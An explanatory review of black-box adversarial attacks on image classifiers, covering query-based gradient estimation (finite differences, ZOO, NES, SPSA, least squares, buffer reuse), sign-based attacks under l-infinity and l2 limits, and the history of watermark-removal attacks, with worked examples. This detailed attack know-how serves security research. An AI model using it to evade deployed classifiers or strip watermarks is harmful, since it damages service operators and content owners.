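# Estimating gradients from queries and signs in black-box attacks, and how accurate the estimates must be

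## What is a black-box attack, and what would an attacker do with a gradient?

In a black-box attack, someone tries to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer when they can send it inputs and read its outputs but cannot see its internal workings. The models are mostly image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The attacker starts from a picture that the model classifies correctly and looks for a small change that makes the answer wrong. An attacker who had the model's parameters could compute the gradient, which shows which way to change each pixel. A black-box attacker has to work out the gradient, or enough of it, from the model's answers.

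### Adversarial examples and their size

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. The perturbation is the difference between the adversarial example and the original input. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, credit Biggio and colleagues (2013) and Szegedy and colleagues (2014) with first identifying the problem. They show a photograph of a bagel that a classifier labels "piano" after a change too small for a person to notice. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes such attacks as evasion attacks, which target a model already trained and in use, whereas poisoning attacks interfere with the training.

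An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns the label the attacker chose beforehand, so an attacker who wants the bagel labelled "piano" fails if the model returns "doughnut".

A model receives a picture as a list of d numbers, called coordinates, one for each colour value of each pixel. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) gives d = 268,203 for Inception v3, a classifier of photographs. A perturbation δ is a list of d changes, one for each coordinate, and researchers usually measure its size in one of two ways. The l2 norm is its Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any one coordinate. A perturbation can be small in one norm and large in the other. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing every coordinate of an Inception v3 input by 0.05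 gives an l-infinity norm of 0.05 and an l2 norm of about 26. Changing a single coordinate by 0.5 gives 0.5 in both norms.

### Loss, gradient and decision boundary

A classifier computes a score for every class, usually a set of probabilities that add up to 1, and its label is the class with the highest score. The loss measures how wrong those scores are. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker adjusts only the input, to raise it.

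The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇L, is a list of d numbers, one for each input coordinate. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate rises. The gradient also gives the slope in any other direction. Multiplying the gradient and the direction coordinate by coordinate and adding the results gives their inner product. For a direction of length 1, the inner product equals the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the loss changes along that direction.

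The decision boundary is the surface on which the predicted class changes. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes it using a margin S. For an untargeted attack, S is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the original class; for a targeted attack, it is the score of the target class minus the highest score among the other classes. The attack succeeds when S is above zero, and the boundary is where S equals zero. At a point on the boundary, the gradient of S is perpendicular to the surface, so it gives the most direct way across.

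### What one query returns

A query is one input sent to the model and the answer it returns. How much an attacker learns from a query depends on the level of access.

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model, including its parameters, and hardly needs to query it. The attacker can compute the exact gradient with respect to the input using backpropagation, the same procedure that computes gradients during training. NIST acknowledges that this setting assumes a lot about the attacker, and says the main reason to study it is to test against the worst case.

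In the score-based setting, each query returns probabilities or other scores. Suppose the attacker brightens one pixel of the bagel and the probability of "bagel" drops from 0.710 to 0.709. The attacker can see even this small drop and can compute the loss before and after it.

In the hard-label setting, also called decision-based, each query returns only the predicted class. The model returns "bagel" both before and after the same change, so the attacker learns almost nothing. The attacker can learn about direction only when the input is so close to the decision boundary that a small change can take it across, which is why hard-label methods go to the boundary first. A score-based attacker can compute the margin S, while a hard-label attacker sees only whether S is positive.

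In intermediate cases, an attacker may know the target's architecture but not its parameters, or may have their own surrogate model and use its gradients as a guess at the target's.

### Two white-box methods: FGSM and PGD

Most black-box attacks that estimate a gradient then use it as a white-box attacker would. The simplest recipe comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

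x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, and ε is the largest change allowed to any coordinate. The sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1 or −1, so every coordinate moves by the full ε, up if increasing it raises the loss and down otherwise.

The rule follows from treating the loss as linear near x. Each coordinate then contributes to the change separately, so under an l-infinity limit of ε, the loss rises most when every coordinate moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. The total increase is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist. In a linear model with n coordinates whose weights have average size m, the output can shift by ε·m·n. This shift grows with n while the l-infinity norm of the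 perturbation stays at ε, so many invisible changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output.

For example, a classifier with three input coordinates might output z = 3x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1 and predict class A when z is positive and class B otherwise. The input (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) belongs to class A, and the model classifies it correctly because z = 0.4. The probability of class A rises with z, so the loss rises as z falls, and the gradient of the loss points along (−3, 1, −0.5). Its signs are (−1, +1, −1), so an FGSM step with ε = 0.1 changes the input to (0.4, 0.5, 0.5). This lowers z by 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.45, to −0.05, and the model now predicts class B.

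For a linear classifier like this one, FGSM is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the limit does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25. A linear model only approximates a neural network, but in 2014 the approximation was good enough for FGSM to make a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits with the same ε.

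When the loss curves, the gradient at the starting point goes out of date as the input moves. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and computing the gradient afresh at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the nearest point within the allowed distance of the original. For an l-infinity limit, projecting means cutting back any coordinate that has moved by more than ε. For an l2 limit it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length ε, and the step itself also changes: the attacker moves along the gradient divided by its own length, ∇L/‖∇L‖₂, in place of the sign vector. As Ilyas and colleagues point out, both steps follow one rule. Among all steps of size 1 in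 the chosen norm, take the one with the largest inner product with the gradient.

One reason to imitate PGD is that Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients will find much better maxima of the loss. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs). The runs ended at many different places, far apart, but with nearly the same loss and no extreme outliers. The experiments could not rule out isolated maxima with a far higher loss, but they showed that gradient methods rarely find them. The team also found adversarial perturbations whose inner product with the gradient at the original image was negative, so the first gradient does not point toward every adversarial example nearby. A gradient is a good guide near the point where it is computed, and an attacker who wants to take more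 than one step has to keep obtaining new ones.

### Two goals

An attacker may want to fool the model within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. This means maximising L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, as in FGSM and PGD, and experimenters report how often the attack succeeds at a given ε and how many queries it took. Or the attacker may want the smallest perturbation that fools the model, which means minimising ‖x′ − x‖ subject to the prediction being wrong. Experimenters then report how the distance shrinks as the number of queries grows. White-box methods for this second problem include the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which Li and colleagues rank with PGD as the most effective gradient-based attacks of their time. Refinement means moving an adversarial example that already fools the model closer to the original.

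The two goals differ in the three-coordinate classifier, whose output has to fall by 0.4 to reach the boundary. An attacker with a fixed l-infinity limit of 0.1 can lower the output by up to 0.45, which is more than enough. With a limit of 0.08, the output can fall by at most 0.36, so no attack can work. The smallest l-infinity perturbation that reaches the boundary is 0.4/4.5, or about 0.089. In the l2 norm, the smallest is 0.4 divided by the length of the weight vector (3, −1, 0.5), or about 0.125, and it points along the gradient of the loss.

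The spare 0.05 is the reason to keep the goals separate. An attacker with room under the limit can get part of the gradient wrong and still cross the boundary, but for an attacker who wants the shortest way across, any error in the direction makes the path longer.

### Judging an estimate

The standard measure of a gradient estimate is its cosine similarity to the true gradient. For an estimate ĝ and a true gradient g it is

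cos(ĝ, g) = ⟨ĝ, g⟩ / (‖ĝ‖₂ · ‖g‖₂)

that is, their inner product divided by both lengths. A value of 1 means that the two point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles and the estimate is useless, and a negative value that following the estimate lowers the loss. Lengths drop out of the formula, which suits the purpose, since PGD discards the length of the gradient anyway. Ilyas and colleagues state the attacker's task in nearly these terms: from a limited number of queries, find a vector of length 1 whose expected inner product with the true gradient is as large as possible.

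A short l2 step along an estimate with cosine similarity c to the true gradient raises the loss c times as much as an equal step along the gradient itself. An attacker of the three-coordinate classifier who knows only that lowering x₁ helps would use the estimate (−1, 0, 0), whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is 3/3.20, or 0.94. For an attacker who knows only that lowering x₃ helps, the similarity is 0.16. Each attacker has one coordinate right and knows nothing about the other two, but the first estimate is better because the loss depends more on x₁ than on x₃. The boundary here is flat, so the distance to it along an estimate is the smallest distance, 0.125, divided by c. That is 0.133 for the first attacker and 0.8 for the second.

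### Queries as the cost

A white-box attacker gets an exact gradient from one backward pass through the network. The most direct black-box substitute is to change one coordinate at a time and measure the effect on the score, which takes one query per coordinate plus one for the starting point. Ilyas and colleagues count 268,204 queries for Inception v3, and PGD would need that many again for its next step.

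Attackers can rarely make unlimited queries. Chen and colleagues mention a commercial image service that accepted 1,800 requests a minute when they wrote. At that rate, one such gradient would take about two and a half hours. They add that services charge for each query, and that an operator may treat a burst of nearly identical inputs as fraud and block it. Much of the field's work has gone into reducing the number of queries. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer report in *SurFree* that the first score-based attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, took hundreds of thousands of queries per image and that later ones took fewer than a thousand. Hard-label attacks went from around a million queries to thousands.

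Hard-label attacks have a precursor in digital watermarking. A digital watermark is a faint pattern that an owner hides in an image. A watermark detector reports only whether the pattern is there, which makes it a hard-label classifier with two classes. Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, observed that a publicly available detector leaks up to one bit about the watermark in each experiment. According to Maho and colleagues, the watermarking literature from 1997 on already contained both the binary search for the boundary and the estimation of a gradient there. The Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack of 2006 combined the two. It picks a random direction and uses binary search to find how far along it the watermark disappears, then changes one coordinate of the direction slightly and searches again. The difference in distance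 gives one component of a gradient, so each component requires a whole binary search. Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007), in *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System*, tried the attack on three images from a public contest, and one round removed the watermarks with a typical change of less than 0.4 of a grey level out of 255. They had recovered the secret key beforehand and could query a copy of the detector on their own computers without limit. Maho and colleagues call HopSkipJumpAttack "very similar" to this method. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, showed that removing a watermark and evading a classifier are the same optimisation problem, and that researchers in the two fields had been working on it in parallel without noticing.

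## How can a gradient be estimated from a model's scores?

An attacker who sees scores can compute the loss at any input with one query. They can then estimate the slope of the loss along a direction from the difference in loss between two nearby inputs, and a gradient is a list of such slopes. All the methods below use these differences, but they vary in which directions the attacker tries and how many. Depending on that choice, estimating one gradient can take anywhere from hundreds of thousands of queries to about a hundred.

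### Finite differences

Write f(x) for the loss at input x, v for a direction of length 1, and δ for a small step. Taylor's theorem gives

f(x + δv) = f(x) + δ⟨∇f(x), v⟩ + (δ²/2) vᵀHv + …

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Subtracting f(x) and dividing by δ leaves

(f(x + δv) − f(x)) / δ = ⟨∇f(x), v⟩ + (δ/2) vᵀHv + …

The first term on the right is the directional derivative, and the remainder shrinks with δ. Two queries, at x and at x + δv, therefore give an approximate slope along v, called a forward difference.

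To get the whole gradient, the attacker can let v be each coordinate direction eₖ in turn, a list of zeros with a 1 in place k. The slope along eₖ is the k-th entry of the gradient, so

∇f(x) ≈ Σₖ eₖ · (f(x + δeₖ) − f(x)) / δ

All d differences use the same query at x, so the estimate takes d + 1 queries. Inception v3 takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 268,203, which gives the 268,204 queries of the last section.

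The three-coordinate classifier from the last section has the output z = 3x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1. The attacker wants to lower z, which means raising f = −z. At (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), f is −0.4. Raising x₁ by 0.01 changes f to −0.43, a slope of −0.03/0.01 = −3. Doing the same for x₂ and x₃ separately gives slopes of 1 and −0.5. These four queries give the exact gradient, (−3, 1, −0.5), because f is linear.

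For a function that does curve, a central difference is more accurate:

(f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)) / (2δ)

The curvature term is the same on both sides of x, so it cancels, and the remaining error shrinks with δ². But the attacker now needs two queries for every direction and can't reuse any of them for other directions.

### How large a step?

The formulas suggest making δ as small as possible. Scores have limited precision, though, and dividing by δ magnifies whatever error they contain. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, worked out the balance for functions with bounded noise. If no score is wrong by more than ν, and the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the error of a forward difference in one coordinate is at most

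Lδ/2 + 2ν/δ

The curvature part grows with δ and the noise part shrinks with it. The sum is smallest at δ = 2√(ν/L).

Suppose L = 4 and ν = 0.000001. The best step is 0.001, and the error is then at most 0.004. A step of 0.1 raises the bound to 0.2, almost entirely because of curvature, and a step of 0.00001 raises it just as much because of noise. For a central difference, the bound is Mδ²/6 + ν/δ, where M limits how fast the curvature changes, and the best step is the cube root of 3ν/M. With M = 3, that step is 0.01, and the error is at most 0.00015. The central difference can therefore use a step ten times longer, which reduces the error from noise.

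An attacker knows neither L nor M for someone else's network, and in practice Ilyas and colleagues treat δ as a setting to tune.

### ZOO: one coordinate at a time

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates the gradient with central differences along coordinates, using δ = 0.0001. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses only function values. The attack adapts the objective of the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack, which adds the squared l2 norm of the perturbation to a penalty that falls to zero once the model is fooled. Carlini and Wagner computed the penalty from values inside the network, but ZOO computes it from the logarithms of the output probabilities. A well-trained network often assigns nearly all the probability to one class, and the logarithm keeps the other classes from having a negligible effect on the penalty.

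At two queries per coordinate, estimating one full gradient of Inception v3 takes 536,406 queries, and a targeted attack may need hundreds of gradients. Chen and colleagues therefore pick 128 coordinates at random for each update, estimate the slopes along them and change only those coordinates, which takes 256 queries. They also reduce the number of coordinates by optimising a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels, with 3,072 coordinates, and enlarging it to full size before adding it to the image. When progress stalls, a hierarchical version of the attack increases the perturbation's resolution to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128. At these higher resolutions, it samples more often from regions where the perturbation has already changed a lot, which tend to lie near the main object.

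On small images, ZOO did nearly as well as the white-box attack. It fooled an MNIST classifier on every untargeted attempt with a mean l2 norm of 1.50, against 1.48 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On CIFAR10 the norms were 0.20 and 0.18. On Inception v3, ZOO was limited to 1,500 updates per image in the 32-by-32 space. It succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images, estimating at most 192,000 coordinate slopes per image, fewer than a full gradient contains. Its perturbations were about three times as long as the white-box ones (1.20 against 0.37). The coarse space and the early stop may both have contributed, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

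As a hard test, the team chose an image of a bagel that the untargeted attack had failed on and tried to make the model classify it as "grand piano", a class to which the model gave a probability of 0.0006%. With every shortcut switched on, the attack first succeeded at update 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the hierarchical scheme, it had not succeeded after 20,000 updates. Chen and colleagues still thought the slopes did not need to be very precise, and pointed out that FGSM works with only their signs.

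### Random directions

Another way to save queries is to measure slopes along random directions that mix all the coordinates. The attacker draws a random vector u, measures the slope s = ⟨∇f(x), u⟩, and uses s·u as a crude estimate of the gradient. This estimate points along u if the loss rises in that direction and along −u if it falls. Its inner product with the true gradient is s², which is never negative, so even a single estimate does not point downhill unless curvature or noise distorts the measured slope.

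Averaging many of these estimates brings in the rest of the gradient. The expected value of s·u is E[uuᵀ]∇f(x), which equals the gradient whenever E[uuᵀ] is the identity matrix, in other words when the entries of u are uncorrelated and have mean square 1. The random gradient-free estimator, or RGF, applies this with forward differences. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, write it for q directions as

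ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ uᵢ · (f(x + δuᵢ) − f(x)) / δ

The estimate takes q + 1 queries. Some versions draw u from the unit sphere, so the average is the gradient divided by d. This scaling doesn't matter to an attacker who uses only the gradient's direction.

Natural evolution strategies, or NES, lead to almost the same formula from a different starting point. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, brought the method to adversarial examples. NES looks at the average loss over a cloud of inputs scattered around x, where the scatter is Gaussian with spread δ. The gradient of that average with respect to x is

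∇E[f(x + δu)] = E[f(x + δu) · u] / δ

The right-hand side contains values of f and no derivatives, so an attacker can estimate it by sampling. Sampling it as it stands works badly. In the three-coordinate example, with δ = 0.01 and u = (1, 1, −1), f(x + δu) is −0.415, and dividing by δ gives −41.5, although the slope along u is only −1.5. The other −40 comes from f(x) itself, which reveals nothing about direction. It averages out over many samples, but as Berahas and colleagues note, the variance explodes as δ goes to zero. Subtracting f(x), as RGF does, removes the problem without changing the expected value. NES removes it by sampling in opposite pairs:

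ĝ = (1/(2qδ)) Σᵢ uᵢ · (f(x + δuᵢ) − f(x − δuᵢ)), with uᵢ Gaussian

Pairing also cancels the error from curvature, as any central difference does. But it halves the number of directions the attacker can test with a given number of queries, so it is a poor choice when the scores are exact and δ is small enough for curvature not to matter.

SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, dates from 1992. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used it to test defences. It too takes paired differences, but it divides by each entry of the direction where NES multiplies:

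ĝⱼ = (f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)) / (2δvⱼ), for each coordinate j

SPSA sets each entry of v to +1 or −1 at random, because a Gaussian entry close to zero would make the quotient huge. Dividing by ±1 is the same as multiplying by it, so with these directions the formula matches that of NES. Uesato and colleagues averaged several such estimates per step. They also tried NES and ZOO, and believed that the choice among the three methods was relatively unimportant.

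Two SPSA directions are enough to show the arithmetic on the three-coordinate classifier, whose gradient is (−3, 1, −0.5). Take δ = 0.01.

- For v = (1, 1, −1), the two values of f are −0.415 and −0.385. The slope is −0.03/0.02 = −1.5, and the estimate is (−1.5, −1.5, 1.5). Its cosine similarity to the gradient is 0.27, and two of its three signs are wrong.
- For v = (1, −1, 1), the values are −0.445 and −0.355. The slope is −4.5, and the estimate is (−4.5, 4.5, −4.5), with a cosine similarity of 0.81.

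Their average is (−3, 1.5, −1.5), which has the same signs as the true gradient and a cosine similarity of 0.96 with it. If opposite directions count as the same, the only other directions with entries of ±1 are (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1). Averaging the estimates from all four directions gives exactly the true gradient, (−3, 1, −0.5).

With a finite δ, the random-direction methods estimate the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the loss averaged over a cloud of points around x. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker as effectively observing this smoothed loss. The cloud can extend further than δ from x. A Gaussian direction in 268,203 dimensions has a length of about 518, so with δ = 0.001 each colour value moves by about 0.001, but the whole input moves by about 0.52 in the l2 norm.

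### Are random directions better than coordinates?

In the small example, two pairs of random queries gave only an approximate gradient, while four queries along the coordinates gave the exact one. Berahas and colleagues concluded that random directions offer no theoretical or practical advantage for standard optimisation methods. They required the estimate's error to be less than a fixed fraction θ of the gradient's length, the usual condition for an optimiser to make reliable progress. Coordinate differences meet this condition with d directions, provided that the noise is small compared with the gradient. Random directions also need a number proportional to d, but a larger one.

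An attacker can use a much less accurate estimate. An error below half the gradient's length implies a cosine similarity of at least 0.87, but a short enough step raises the loss whenever the cosine similarity is positive. With a hundred queries in 268,203 dimensions the similarity is small, but an attacker can still take a step along the estimate and query the model again. Random directions also suit an l-infinity limit, because a hundred of them give a rough guess at the sign of every coordinate, while a hundred coordinate differences leave 268,103 coordinates with no estimate. The attacker can then move every coordinate by the full step and gain from the slight majority of correct guesses.

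The NES attack of 2018 worked this way. Ilyas and colleagues fed the sign of the estimate into PGD, using 50 sampled points per gradient and δ = 0.001. On 1,000 ImageNet images, with a randomly chosen target class for each and an l-infinity limit of 0.05, they fooled Inception v3 in 99.2% of cases, with a median of 11,550 queries. That is enough for about 230 gradient estimates, but less than a twentieth of the queries needed to estimate one full gradient coordinate by coordinate. They reported needing two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO. The comparison was indirect, since ZOO minimises the l2 norm and keeps making queries after its first success.

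In *Prior Convictions*, later the same year, Ilyas and colleagues ran NES under a stricter limit of 10,000 queries per image, this time untargeted and on 10,000 images. Against Inception v3 under an l-infinity limit, it failed on 22.2% of images and averaged 1,735 queries when it succeeded. Under an l2 limit, it failed on 34.4% and averaged 2,938 queries per success. These averages exclude images on which the attack ran out of queries, so they understate how many queries a typical image needs. Two other classifiers were easier to fool in the l-infinity tests, even though the team had tuned the attack only for Inception v3. Successful attacks averaged 1,397 queries on ResNet-50, with a 10.4% failure rate, and 764 on VGG16, with a 10.5% failure rate.

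Later attacks have beaten those figures, but the estimators are still in use. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses both the paired and the forward-difference formula to steer an image generator. In this attack, the attacker's small steps change the generator's internal representation of the picture, not its pixels.

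### The gradient estimation problem

If rough gradient estimates are good enough for an attack, the attacker wants the best estimate obtainable with a given number of queries. Ilyas and colleagues call this the gradient estimation problem. They measure success, as in the last section, by the expected inner product E[⟨ĝ, g⟩] of a length-1 estimate ĝ with the true gradient g. The expectation is over the estimation method's random choices. Later queries may depend on earlier answers.

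They then treat each finite difference as a measurement of g. If the attacker measures slopes along k directions, and the matrix A has those directions as its rows, the answers form a list y with

Ag = y

This is a system of k equations in d unknowns. With k = 100 and d = 268,203, infinitely many gradients fit the answers perfectly. A classical way to choose among them is minimum-norm least squares, which picks the shortest vector that fits:

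ĝ_LS = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

NES multiplies each direction by its slope and adds the results, which in the same notation is, up to a scale factor,

ĝ_NES = Aᵀy

The two estimates differ only in the factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹, which corrects for overlap between directions. The entries of AAᵀ are the inner products of the directions. If the directions all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, AAᵀ is the identity matrix and the estimates are equal.

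In three dimensions, the directions (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1) overlap noticeably, with a cosine similarity of −1/3. Least squares applied to the slopes −1.5 and −4.5 gives (−3, 0.75, −0.75), whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is 0.994, compared with 0.96 for the plain average. This estimate is the part of the gradient that lies in the plane of the two directions, so no other estimate in that plane is more accurate. In 268,203 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.002, so least squares has almost no overlap to correct.

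Ilyas and colleagues turn this into a theorem. When the rows of A are Gaussian with expected squared length 1, then with probability at least 1 − p,

⟨ĝ_LS, g⟩ − ⟨ĝ_NES, g⟩ ≤ O(√((k/d) · log³(k/p))) · ‖g‖²

The right-hand side vanishes as k/d goes to zero, but the bound is weak for realistic numbers. For k = 100 and d = 300,000, they calculate a bound of 1.25‖g‖². The least-squares inner product can never exceed ‖g‖², and on average it is k/d times that, or ‖g‖²/3,000, so the bound is no constraint. A step in their proof supports the claim better, because it bounds the gap by the size of (AAᵀ)⁻¹ − I multiplied by the NES inner product. For 100 Gaussian directions in 300,000 dimensions, standard results on random matrices put all the eigenvalues of AAᵀ within about 4% of 1. The two inner products then agree to within about 4%, which justifies calling the methods nearly equal.

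The equivalence matters because least squares has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator when there are enough measurements to determine g and the errors are Gaussian with equal variance. When there are far fewer measurements than coordinates, least squares has the smallest variance among estimators that fit the measurements exactly. Both results take the directions as given, so they don't establish which directions are best to measure.

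They also assume that the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. Setting the unmeasured part to zero, as the minimum-norm solution does, is the best guess if the gradient is as likely to point one way as the opposite way in every unmeasured direction. Prior knowledge about the gradient could improve the guess. For example, if the gradient were sparse, with only a few large entries, methods from compressed sensing could find those entries with few measurements. Ilyas and colleagues found no significant sparsity in the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images, either in the pixel basis or in two others. They did find other regularities, which their bandit attacks use to do better than NES.

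### Reusing earlier queries

NES discards its query results after every step. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces ZoAR, a method that keeps them. Its starting point is that choosing a random perturbation and observing the loss is like taking one action and receiving one reward in reinforcement learning. The forward-difference estimator with Gaussian directions is identical to REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In REINFORCE, subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces variance, and in the estimator that baseline is f(x).

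ZoAR borrows two techniques from reinforcement learning. It replaces the single value f(x) with the average b of recent losses, and it stores the directions and losses from the last N steps in a buffer. With K new queries per step, the buffer holds m = N·K pairs (u, y), and the estimate uses all of them:

ĝ = (1/(m − 1)) Σ u · (y − b) / δ

With N = 6, for example, each estimate averages over six times as many directions as the attacker queried at the current step. But the old losses were measured at earlier inputs. Qiu and colleagues prove that the expected value of ĝ is the average of the smoothed gradients at the last N points, not the gradient at the current one. A longer buffer therefore lowers the variance but adds bias, which grows with the distance the input moves at each step.

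ZoAR was tested on a convolutional network trained on MNIST by counting the iterations before the first successful attack, averaged over five runs. Each row below is for a different update rule, which turns the gradient estimate into a step.

| Update rule | Standard estimator | Averaged baseline only | Baseline and reuse | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-AdaZO | 2,330 | 1,240 | 856 | 2.72× |
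| ZO-AdaMM | 6,530 | 3,260 | 1,100 | 5.92× |

The averaged baseline alone roughly halved the number of iterations under both rules. Reuse helped more under ZO-AdaMM, probably because R-AdaZO already reduces variance by itself, as the team suggests. MNIST images have only 784 coordinates, so the attack results are weak evidence about ImageNet-sized inputs. On three of four synthetic functions with 10,000 coordinates, ZoAR with N = 6 ran 8 to 16 times faster than the standard estimator. Its advantage depends on consecutive gradients being similar, and the optimality result for NES assumes no such advance knowledge.

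## What does the sign of each gradient coordinate reveal, and what does it leave out?

The NES attack of 2018 used 50 queries for each gradient estimate, then kept only the sign of each coordinate. An attacker who needs only the signs might use fewer queries by estimating them directly. How much the attacker loses by ignoring the magnitudes depends on which norm limits the perturbation.

### The sign vector and the one-bit answer

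The gradient sign vector has one entry for each coordinate, which is +1 if raising that coordinate raises the loss and −1 if raising it lowers the loss. A one-bit answer is the sign of a single directional derivative. The attacker learns from it whether the loss rises or falls along one direction, and moving in that direction usually changes many coordinates at once. The two are easy to confuse because people loosely call both "the sign of the gradient".

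In the three-coordinate classifier, the gradient of the loss is (−3, 1, −0.5), so the sign vector is (−1, +1, −1). Suppose the attacker learns only whether the loss rises or falls along (1, 1, 1). The gradient's entries add up to −2.5, so the loss falls. This rules out only one of the eight possible sign vectors, (+1, +1, +1), because any sign vector with a negative entry is consistent with a falling loss. The attacker can learn one coordinate's sign from a one-bit answer along that coordinate, but learning the whole sign vector this way takes d answers.

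The names of attacks add to the confusion because "sign" refers to different things in them. SignHunter, introduced in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019), looks for the gradient sign vector. *Sign-OPT* (2019) describes a hard-label attack in which a single query gives the one-bit sign of a directional derivative.

### Why signs are enough under an l-infinity limit

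For a linear loss, the FGSM step is the best one within an l-infinity limit, and an attacker needs only the signs of the gradient's coordinates to take it. A step along the gradient itself does worse. With ε = 0.1, the sign step lowers the three-coordinate classifier's output by 0.45, more than the 0.4 needed to fool it. A step along the gradient must be scaled down until its largest entry has size 0.1, which gives (−0.1, 0.033, −0.017) and lowers the output by only 0.34, so the attack fails even with the exact gradient.

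Magnitudes matter again once some of the signs are wrong. A wrong sign on a coordinate with gradient entry gₖ leaves the output 2ε|gₖ| higher than the correct sign would. If the attacker gets the sign for x₃ wrong, the output still falls by 0.35, just short of the boundary, but if they get the sign for x₁ wrong, it rises by 0.15.

### What signs lose under an l2 limit

An l2 limit restricts the length of the step, so the best direction is the gradient's own. The sign vector has length √d, and its inner product with the gradient g is ‖g‖₁, the gradient's l1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Its cosine similarity to the gradient is therefore

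cos(sign(g), g) = ‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂)

In *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) use this formula to argue against sign steps. Its value is 1 when all gradient entries have the same magnitude, and it falls towards 1/√d as one entry dominates.

For the three-coordinate gradient, the formula gives 4.5/(1.73 × 3.20), or 0.81. The l2 distance to the boundary is 0.154 along the sign vector and 0.125 along the gradient.

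If the d entries of a long gradient are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, and the gradient's length is about σ√d. The cosine similarity between the gradient and its sign vector is then about 0.80 however large d is, and following the signs to a flat boundary takes a path about 25% longer than necessary. The similarity is much lower for a gradient with 10,000 coordinates, of which 100 have magnitude 10 and the other 9,900 have magnitude 0.1. The l1 norm is 1,990 and the l2 norm is about 100.5, so the cosine similarity is 1,990/(100 × 100.5), or about 0.20. Even with every sign correct, the path is about five times as long as necessary, because the sign vector gives every coordinate the same magnitude, including the 9,900 that each hardly affect the loss.

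The same comparison of norms comes up in training, where sign steps reduce communication between machines. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) found in *signSGD* that the relative l1 and l2 norms of the gradient, its noise and the curvature indicate whether sign steps or ordinary gradient steps suit a problem better.

Real image gradients are probably closer to the Gaussian case than to the extreme one. Ilyas and colleagues found no significant sparsity in the gradients they examined. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly plotted the magnitudes of gradient entries for 1,000 images from each of MNIST, CIFAR10 and ImageNet, and found them fairly concentrated, with some exceptions. These plots don't determine the cosine similarity, though, because many values near zero and a few much larger ones would also look concentrated.

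### Are signs cheaper to find than a gradient?

An attacker who flips one coordinate at a time needs d + 1 queries to find all d signs. Forward differences recover the full gradient with the same number of queries, so finding just the signs takes fewer queries only if each query gives information about many signs at once.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly start from an idealised query of this kind. The Hamming distance between two sign vectors is the number of places where they differ. Imagine an oracle that takes a guess at the sign vector and returns its Hamming distance h from the true one. Each answer is one of d + 1 numbers, so it carries at most log₂(d + 1) bits, while the sign vector contains d bits. Identifying every possible sign vector therefore takes at least

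d / log₂(d + 1)

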